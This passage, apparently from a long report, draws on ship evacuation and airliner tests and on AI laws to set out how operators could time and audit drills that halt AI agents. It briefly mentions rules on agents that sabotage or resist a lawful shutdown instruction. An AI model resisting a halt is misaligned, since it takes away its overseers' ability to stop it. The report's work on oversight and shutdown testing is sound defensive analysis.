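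| Olympia Palace | Ferry with cabins | 240 and 270 |

According to a SAFEGUARD newsletter, about 4,300 of these passengers took part. They knew there would be a drill during the voyage, but not when. The drills took place at sea, whereas almost all assembly drills take place in port.

Researchers filmed the passengers with 106 cameras on the cruise ship and about 30 on each ferry. They used the footage to work out 2,366 response times, each measured from the alarm until a passenger set off for an assembly station. Passengers also wore infrared tags, which recorded when they passed beacons around the ship.

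The cruise-ship drill began towards the end of breakfast. Galea, Deere and colleagues (2014) report in *A Validation Data-Set and Suggested Validation Protocol for Ship Evacuation Models* that some passengers moved at once and one took 23 minutes. On the curve they fitted to the data, half the passengers had responded within about two and a half minutes, but one in 20 took longer than about 11 minutes.

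The two drills on SuperSpeed 1 involved different passengers but produced very similar response times, which suggests that a few drills may be informative. But Brown (2012) reports that people took considerably longer to respond in the cruise ship's public areas than in the ferry's, and longer still in cabins. A halt time for refund agents may likewise be a poor guide to the halt time for agents that do other work.

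The captain ended the cruise-ship drill after 29 minutes. The last arrival in the published data came at 27 minutes 17 seconds, but the researchers left out 171 people who wore tags, some because they arrived after the captain declared the drill over. Leaving them out was reasonable for testing software, but in a halt drill, leaving out the agents that stopped late would remove the ones that matter most.

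Galea and colleagues compared the drill with maritimeEXODUS, a program that simulates evacuations. They gave it the measured response times, the passengers' approximate starting positions and their assembly stations, and ran it 50 times. Its total assembly times were 0.1% to 14% too short, an error that IMO's 25% margin would cover. This suggests the program handles corridors and stairs well, but it didn't have to predict how long people would take to respond.

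Two other programs also passed SAFEGUARD's tests. However, Galea's group at the University of Greenwich develops maritimeEXODUS and proposed the pass marks for the cruise ship after seeing how the program had done. The group had only one real drill on that ship to compare with, so nobody knows whether that morning's drill was typical.

Three of the five drills produced no usable set of arrival times. A beacon failed on SuperSpeed 1, and in both drills on Olympia Palace more than half the passengers were already in the assembly stations when the alarm sounded. Before a halt drill, somebody should check that the logs are recording and the agents are busy. Comparing the shop's clock with the payment company's would also help. SAFEGUARD did a similar check of its tags against cameras and found the tags about five seconds behind.

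### What the sea trials left out

SAFEGUARD's passengers walked across the decks in normal conditions during an ordinary voyage. But the project's researchers also reviewed 135 passenger-ship accidents from 1999 to 2009 and found that 20% of evacuations took place on a listing ship and 12% with smoke in the superstructure.

Researchers could only simulate a leaning ship or a severe fire. With a cruise ship leaning 20 degrees, daytime assembly took 23% longer on average. A severe fire that closed every staircase in one section of the ship added 34% to assembly time in the slow runs that the IMO uses for its limit. Slower walking through smoke had little effect, so nearly all the delay came from the lost stairs. The simulation of the leaning ship ignored handrails and families keeping together, so its figure may be too low.

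Darkness and sleep are harder to allow for. One drill on Olympia Palace began at 00:40, but the project still had no good data on how long sleeping passengers take to respond. The usual method adds 400 seconds to everyone's response time at night, a figure that CORDIS calls arbitrary. Nobody measured fear, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow researchers to terrify 2,000 passengers.

The result about the stairs suggests that losing a route may matter more than everything running a little slowly. The shop should therefore run some halt drills with its main stop command switched off and time the backup.

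### Two rules that require a timed demonstration

SOLAS doesn't require a timed evacuation of a whole ship, but the rules for fast ferries and airliners require something like it. IMO's *Adoption of the International Code of Safety for High-Speed Craft, 2000* (2000) applies to the ferries. The US rule for airliners, *Emergency evacuation* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats.

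| | High-speed craft | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One-third of the fire protection time, after subtracting 7 minutes | 90 seconds |
| End of the clock | Last person in a survival craft | Last person on the ground |
| Exits | One side, whichever should be slower | Half of them |
| Setting | Calm harbour | Darkness, with the aircraft level on its wheels |
| People | Normal health, mixed sexes and ages | Normal health, at least 40% women and at least 35% over 50 |

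The fire protection time is how long the craft's fire-resisting structure should hold. If it is 60 minutes, the limit is

(60 − 7) ÷ 3 = 17 minutes 40 seconds

The seven minutes allow for detecting the fire and trying to put it out. According to IMO guidance reproduced on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, dividing by three allows for age, disability, smoke, waves and people who don't follow the procedure.

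The clock starts at different points on different craft. On category A craft, it starts at the first announcement to abandon the craft, with passengers in their normal places and their lifejackets still to put on. On category B craft, which must have a second safe area where people can shelter from a fire, it starts at the order to abandon, when passengers may already be waiting at assembly stations in lifejackets. Two ferries may therefore both report 15 minutes when only one of those times includes passengers leaving their normal places and putting on lifejackets.

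The main weakness of the ferry test is that it takes place in a calm harbour with healthy people, and it can't show whether the safety factor of three is enough to account for worse conditions. A design also needs only one demonstration unless its evacuation arrangements change substantially, so the crew on a given day may never have taken part in one. They can watch a recording, because the code requires video of the demonstration for the training manual.

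The airliner test is realistic in some ways. Crew members must stay seated until the signal, and passengers carry three life-size dolls to represent infants, according to the text on CustomsMobile. But Pilotfriend's *Appendix J to Part 25* allows manufacturers to use ramps to get people down from the wing. Manufacturers can also avoid a full demonstration if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts analysis and smaller tests instead.

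The most serious criticism is that the usual test opens one exit of each pair, which spreads the open exits along the cabin, while in real fires they are often not spread out. In *Investigating the impact of retrieval of carry-on luggage by passengers*, Galea, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) simulated a common type of airliner with half its exits open (both front doors and two exits over one wing), a pattern that often occurs in fatal accidents. The evacuation took 121 seconds on average, and even the fastest of 1,000 runs took 110. When a quarter of the passengers tried to collect their bags, the average rose to 137 seconds and the slowest run took 200.

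Fifty-five people died in the 1985 fire at Manchester Airport. Fitzgerald (1990), writing about safety on oil platforms, argued that everyone should have had time to escape if they had moved as fast as people do in the certification test, and warned against timing evacuations with fit, freshly briefed young people in tracksuits.

The FAA's record of real evacuations is more reassuring. FAA (2022) reviewed about 290 of them and judged overall safety to be very high, although in about a quarter the aircraft wasn't level because part of its landing gear had failed. The record is incomplete because nobody systematically collects data on evacuations that don't count as accidents. Congress asked the agency to study more realistic conditions by May 2025, but the study was still unfinished a year later, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026).

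The ferry rule is the better one to copy here for a halt drill. The shop should switch off the stop route whose loss would delay the halt longest, rather than one it can easily do without.

### What twelve passes are worth

Suppose the shop holds a halt drill every month for a year and meets its limit each time. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of twelve passes in a row is (1 − p)¹². Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave reasonably open:

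p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

At 95% confidence, the shop can say only that it would miss the limit in fewer than about 22% of emergencies. That is a modest claim for a year's work. (The shortcut of dividing three by the number of tests gives 25%, which is a little too high for so few drills.)

Smaller limits need many more drills:

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures | Time at one a month |
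|---|---|---|
| 22% | 12 | 1 year |
| 10% | 29 | 2 years 5 months |
| 5% | 59 | 4 years 11 months |
| 1% | 299 | 24 years 11 months |

No operator will run the same agents for 25 years. Automatic tests can produce hundreds of results about the stop command in a week, which is enough for the shop to show that its software stops reliably. These tests don't show whether a manager will hesitate, so the shop will remain quite uncertain about its staff.

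Even the 22% holds only if the drills are independent and resemble the emergency. If the shop held all twelve on Tuesday mornings with the same shift leader, it has tested only that situation, and the results would be the same even if the Sunday night shift were certain to fail. Earlier passes also become less relevant after a major change to the software.

One failure in twelve drills, instead of none, raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 22% to about 34%, so testers may be tempted to look for a reason not to count the failed drill.

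### Why the slowest drill matters most

Suppose the shop has a limit of 15 minutes, and its last ten halt times, in minutes, were

9, 7, 8, 12, 6, 9, 24, 7, 10, 8

The seventh drill missed the limit by nine minutes, and the speed of the others can't make up for that, even though the average is exactly 10 minutes. If the agents issue £500 of wrong refunds a minute and the money becomes unrecoverable after 15 minutes, that halt would have cost £4,500. Finishing in six minutes instead of 12 would have saved no more money, because in both cases the shop could still cancel every refund.

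One failure in ten is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 39%, so it is more useful to find out what happened in the seventh drill than to estimate the rate. Perhaps it was the only drill held on a Sunday night, and the record of stages shows that reaching a deputy took 15 of the 24 minutes. In that case, the shop should fix the telephone list and hold another drill on a Sunday night. If it drops the 24-minute result as an outlier, the average improves to 8.4 minutes, but a deputy will be just as hard to reach on a Sunday night.

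The slowest of ten drills may still be faster than the response in a bad emergency. If an operator plans for the time it will beat in 95% of emergencies, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten drills will be faster than that time. The operator would need 59 drills to be 95% sure of seeing at least one slower drill. With fewer drills, it makes sense to leave some room between the slowest drill time and the limit.

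One slow agent can also determine a drill's result. If 199 agents stop in four minutes and one takes 20, the halt time is 20 minutes, and in next month's drill it might be five. Galea and colleagues had the same problem in the ship simulations, where one unlucky passenger could greatly lengthen the total time, so they compared the whole curve of arrivals. The shop can record when half, 95% and all of its agents had stopped. The shop passes or fails on the last figure, and the other two show whether one agent was slow or all of them were.

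### Making the test too easy

A poorly prepared operator can still get good drill results, often without meaning to cheat. A manager who moves a drill to 6 a.m. to spare customers may end up testing the halt when only 20 agents are running. Idle agents are easier to halt than busy ones, and staff notice a fault more easily if they have seen it before. To guard against this, the operator can draw the hour and the type of fault at random from a list that includes difficult cases.

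Staff who have rehearsed all week will do better than staff who haven't. The code for high-speed craft allows the crew to prepare for a demonstration but doesn't allow special drilling of the passengers. When an airliner evacuation test also covers the airline's own procedures, the flight attendants must come from a regularly scheduled crew. The shop should likewise test whoever is on shift. Agents may also behave better than usual if they recognise a drill, and keeping the date secret among staff won't correct for that.

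The easiest way to make a halt look faster is to start the clock late. If the clerk starts it when the shift leader speaks up, the recorded time for the sample drill is eight minutes instead of 14. The shop should take the start time from the payment company's log and write down before the drill what counts as the start and the end. In a real emergency there is no planted refund, so somebody has to search the logs afterwards for the first sign of the problem.

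Repeating a drill until it succeeds can be hard to spot. Galea and colleagues point out that a software company could rerun its 50 simulations until one batch met the researchers' criteria. If a halt meets the time limit only half the time, an operator that makes three attempts and reports the best will pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The operator should therefore log every attempt, including those the controller called off.

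### Reading the results

| Result | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows "command sent" after one minute | The control system issued the command | That any agent stopped |
| All 200 registered agents have stopped | The command reached every agent on the list | Whether other agents or queued refunds are still active |
| No refunds for ten minutes afterwards | The ordinary queue is empty | Whether a timer is set for later |
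| A 14-minute halt in an announced drill | Staff who are expecting a fault can meet a 15-minute limit | How soon they would notice one on a normal day |
| A pass with the main stop command switched off | The backup works at that number of agents | Whether it works when logins or networks have failed too |
| Twelve passes and no failures | A failure rate below about 22%, in similar conditions | Performance on an untested shift or after a major change |
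| An average of 10 minutes over ten drills | Roughly how long a typical halt takes | How often a halt misses the limit |
| One failure in ten | At least one thing to fix | Whether such failures are rare |
| A drill that the controller called off | Whatever made it unsafe to continue | Whether the halt would have met the limit |

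## Who requires and inspects such drills

So far the refund shop has chosen its own time limit, timed its own drills and judged its own results. If it skipped half the drills, nobody outside the company would know. A ship's officers have less freedom, because SOLAS requires them to hold drills and lets people who don't work for the shipowner check on them.

### Who checks a ship's drills

The log is the first check, and it records more than drills. The Hong Kong Marine Department's *SOLAS III/ Regulation 19 Emergency training and drills* reprints rules that also require the crew to inspect the boats and launching gear every week and log a report. The crew must confirm, among other things, that the lifeboat hooks are "properly and completely reset", since a badly reset hook can drop the boat.

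Surveyors provide the second check. They work for the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) or for a private society acting on its behalf. At each annual survey, they thoroughly examine the launching gear, and the winch brake is then tested at full lowering speed.

Shipowners can choose their flag, and some flag states are less strict than others, so SOLAS also lets inspectors in foreign ports board ships. If they have clear grounds to believe that the crew doesn't know essential safety procedures, they can ask to see a drill and detain the ship until the crew corrects the problems. Owners take the threat of detention seriously because a detained ship earns no money.

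Even port inspectors don't test speed. SOLAS requires drills to be held, as far as practicable, "as if there were an actual emergency". But under IMO's guidance on port inspections, crews should work at a safe pace and inspectors should not expect drills in real time.

The log is the weak point because recording a drill takes a minute, while holding one takes a tired crew an hour, and the officer who signs the entry may be the one who would have had to organise the drill. Some logged drills therefore never happened, and a surveyor can't tell which from a tidy log. Asking the crew to lower a boat is a much better test. Other documents can mislead in the same way, as the Costa Concordia's muster list did.

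Halts of AI agents should be harder to invent, because a real one leaves traces in other companies' records. Suppose the refund shop has logged 12 drills in a year, and four of them never happened. An inspector picks three entries at random and asks the payment company whether refunds stopped at those times. The chance of picking at least one invented drill is

1 − (8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10) ≈ 75%

With five entries, it is 93%. The inspector can also ask the shift leader to halt ten agents on the spot, as a port inspector asks a crew to run a drill.

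### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to choose between job applicants or decide who gets credit. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which must bring it "to a halt in a safe state".

The Act originally applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Agents that refund broken parcels are probably not high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to the shop.

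The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must build the stop button, explain the oversight measures in the instructions, and test before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign overseers with the necessary training and authority, which is the closest the Act comes to a muster list. Like the 30-minute rule for lifeboats, Article 14 concerns what the equipment can do, but it sets no time limit for the halt. It also doesn't require anyone to practise a halt after the system goes into use.

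Public authorities can't stop an AI system themselves, but Perez explains that they can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous one within at most 15 working days. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its own use and tell the provider and the authorities. The Act sets out who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

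Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. If a firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, it becomes the provider, even though the original company may still run the model. The original company must then give the new provider technical help, but mainly to show that the system complies with the Act. A joint halt drill would quickly show whether the new provider can reach anyone who controls the model.

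The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind companies build agents on. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.

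### What the US bill would require

The U.S. bill most directly about stopping AI is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, which excludes a business as small as the refund shop.

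The bill requires a shutdown capability but sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no regular tests. If the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to act after a serious incident, the company must preserve the model and its activity data, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The government must then verify this by an audit, an inspection or similar means. Because the bill requires no check before an order, a company could be fully testing its switch for the first time during a real emergency.

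The Secretary could partly fill the gap. The bill calls for a detailed rule within 90 days of enactment and voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and either could describe a timed drill.

Two of the bill's clauses might affect whether companies hold drills. Under the first, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that finds a broken switch in a drill can therefore repair it in that time without fear of a fine. But a company that never tests its switch may not discover a defect until the switch fails in an emergency, and it might then argue that its 30 days have only just begun.

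The second clause defines the incidents that a company must report within 15 days. They include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It is unclear whether a live drill on real customers' work counts as structured testing, and so whether a company must report an agent that resists during one. Cautious lawyers might advise the company to drill only on isolated copies. The Secretary could remove the doubt by stating that a drill announced to the government in advance counts as structured testing.

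A company that ignores an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, much more than a detained ship usually costs its owner. The smallest company covered earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so each day of ignoring the order could cost it nearly 15 days of that revenue.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in tests, while the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

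Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals, none of which is law, go further on who may order a halt. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could be well placed to watch a halt drill, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that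 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November for a state power to order an immediate shutdown and for verified procedures to contain risks.

### What forty instruments leave out

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Only three of those apply to a running system: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The other four apply to a service or its use.

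| Instrument | What it provides for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body | None |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | After an investigation, a minister may order a company to end a violation | None for stopping |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (in force 2026) | After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities may require this | None for stopping |
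| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and regulators may suspend a service | "Promptly" |
| China's rules on human-like chat services (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that presents a major security threat, and keep the records | None for stopping |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content | 96 hours |

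None of the halting provisions that Perez reproduces requires a rehearsed, timed halt. California's deadline comes closest to a time limit, but it applies to a labelling failure, and the system keeps running for everyone else. China's Cybersecurity Law, which is not among Perez's forty instruments, does require operators of critical information infrastructure to rehearse their emergency plans regularly, but it doesn't require them to time a halt of AI agents.

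Korea's emergency shutdown power is the most far-reaching in the table and perhaps the hardest to use. Dozens of agency heads might request a shutdown from a developer, service provider or user, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Nothing specifies which agency head should contact which recipient. Even one rehearsal would probably show whether the agencies have the right contact details.

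American state laws mostly deal with reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are not drills, but an auditor could reasonably ask for the records of halt drills.

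Perez's most useful criticism is that the laws treat an AI system as if it had one switch. An agent can be stopped in at least six places: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places. No law in force covers the last three, requires a halt at several places at once, or sets the order of the halts.

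At the refund shop, the developer controls the model, the shop controls the agents' program, and the payment company controls the queue. A law that binds only one of the three can't guarantee a halt. Perez proposes that everyone whose help is needed agree on a plan before the system goes into use. An inspector could then test the plan by asking the shop to call the payment company and timing the response.

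Most of the laws also let the regulated company judge whether the situation is serious enough to require a stop. Only Korea's emergency shutdown and one power in Vietnam's law depend on someone else's assessment of the risk. The person who has to admit the danger is often the one it embarrasses, as on the Costa Concordia.

### What AI companies have promised

Voluntary commitments are not much better. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of its most capable models, committed it to run exercises for emergencies, including one that required restricting access to a released model. Perez finds that version 3.4, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in some circumstances, but doesn't address a model that is already running. The promise of exercises therefore seems to have been dropped,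 though Anthropic may still run them.

Google DeepMind's framework also doesn't cover stopping a model already in use. OpenAI's provides for halting further development, which is different from stopping a model in use. When OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026, development continued under tighter controls. OpenAI's 30-minute targets for pausing its own agents are more specific than anything in these frameworks, but they apply to real alerts and don't commit the company to drills.

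Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 comes closest to requiring a halt time. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every place where the system runs. A written estimate is less convincing than a measured time, as Google's slow red button showed, but the requirement at least makes developers consider how long a halt would take.

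Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent assessors work inside the company, but neither has promised to hold a timed halt for them. Perez notes that these arrangements rest on contracts instead of law. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes Anthropic giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. With that much access, they could presumably watch a drill and publish the time, if Anthropic held one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, each with an agreed scope, and their assessors could watch a halt only if that scope allows it.

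Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also pressed developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The voluntary accord that several companies signed with the president in September recommends such audits but doesn't mention halting an AI system.

When access is voluntary, a company can refuse it. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs, and OpenAI declined. A port inspector would detain a ship whose master refused to show the log.

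Smaller operators may have more success with contracts. According to TechTarget, some companies already ask their AI suppliers for clauses resembling a kill switch. The refund shop could ask the payment company for the right to hold all refunds at any hour, and for two joint drills a year. The contract should include the drills, because otherwise the shop will have a right that nobody has tried to use.

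### Trading firms and crewless ships

Finance already has something close to a compulsory halt test. Trading programs can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a fault, so the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use them to have a "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, much as a company that runs AI agents needs a register of them.

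Each year the firm must assess its systems and test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy trading. The test uses double the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. Under the same rule, if the refund shop had peaked at 200 agents, it would have to test at 400. The firm must also test its disruption plans every year and be able to shut down a program without causing disorder in the market. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event.

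These rules show that a regulator can require a stop and an annual test of it without ruining an industry. They also have gaps that a rule for AI agents would need to fill. The word "immediately" sets no measurable time limit, and the five-second limit covers the alert but not the decision that follows. The firm's own risk staff write the annual report, and its managers approve it. Cancelling orders also doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. Stopping is also easier in trading than it is for most agents, because an unaccepted order is easy to cancel and leaves nothing half-finished.

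Shipping faces a similar problem with ships that sail with few or no people aboard. IMO drafted a voluntary code for them, planned for adoption in May 2026. In the drafts, the designer defines the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. If the ship can no longer stay within them, for example because it has lost contact with its operators ashore, it must enter a "fallback state" that the designer planned in advance.

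This is more useful than a stop button, because cutting the engines in a busy shipping lane could cause a collision. Depending on where the ship is, the right fallback might be to hold position or to continue slowly to open water. The same approach would suit agents whose operator can't reach them. A refund agent that loses contact with its control system could finish its current refund and start no others. The shop can test this by disconnecting one agent and watching what it does.

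### Should halt drills be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring drills by law is that an operator who counts only its own losses will drill too rarely. The refund shop's best interval between full halts was about 54 days, assuming one emergency a year that costs the shop £15,000. Suppose that emergency also costs customers and banks £45,000, which the shop never has to repay. The total loss is then four times as large, which halves the best interval to about 27 days, but a manager who counts only the shop's own losses will still choose 54.

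Drills also cost other people money, and a careless rule could easily demand too many. At £300 each, weekly full halts would cost the shop £15,600 a year, more than it would lose in the emergency. For a developer whose model serves millions of people, even a ten-minute halt might interrupt hospitals and banks that had not agreed to take part. Both the *AI Kill Switch Act* and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, recognise that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer can limit the disruption by halting a small share of its service at a quiet hour, with notice to customers, and testing the rest on a copy.

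Perez suggests making these halts safer by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep up a minimum service, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, while their AI is off. Practising this during the developer's drill would make the interruption useful to both sides. If a hospital can't manage for ten minutes with advance notice, it would be much better to learn that in a drill than in a real emergency.

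Once people have downloaded a model to their own machines, its developer can't switch off their copies, so the developer's shutdown drills can't cover them. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which started a debate about open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The bill covered only the versions that the developer controlled. For copies outside the developer's control, a duty to drill makes sense only for whoever runs the agents.

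A published drill report could also help someone planning to misuse the agents, for example by revealing that the backup stop fails when the login system is down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, and California and New York already keep incident reports out of public records. But if everything is secret, customers can't tell a careful operator from a careless one. Port inspection results, including detentions, are public. A regulator could do something similar for AI by publishing the date of each operator's last witnessed halt, the operation tested, the time limit and the time achieved, while leaving out how the stop works.

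Box-ticking is probably the most serious danger, since a ship's crew can easily log a drill it never held. Fining operators for failing a compulsory drill would encourage them to make their drills easy. It seems better to punish missing or false records, and failures left unrepaired, than a slow halt. The 30-day period in the US bill does this reasonably well, if the law also requires tests. The inspector, not the operator, should choose the hour of some drills.

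An inspector also has to understand the system well enough to recognize when a test is too easy. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned article for risk managers, warns that a reviewer who sees only what a laboratory selects is external but not independent. It uses the term "paper control" for a shutdown order that nobody can carry out. It recommends a discussion exercise, followed by a live drill where feasible.

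A single time limit for every operator would be a mistake, because the time to harm varies so much between kinds of agent. The regulator could instead require each operator to calculate its time to harm, set its own limit below that, and show the calculation to an inspector. IMO's evacuation analysis is partly similar, although IMO sets the limits itself. Operators would be tempted to overestimate the time to harm, so the inspector would need the authority to reject the calculation.

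A compulsory drill seems worthwhile for a large operator whose agents could seriously hurt outsiders. The case is much weaker for a shop with 200 refund agents, which could get most of the benefit from its contract with the payment company. The rule for large operators could start with one witnessed live halt a year on a share of the agents. Operators would have to record the time but not meet a limit, because so few have published a halt time that any limit a regulator chose today would be a guess. SOLAS also required drills long before it set a time limit for the boats.
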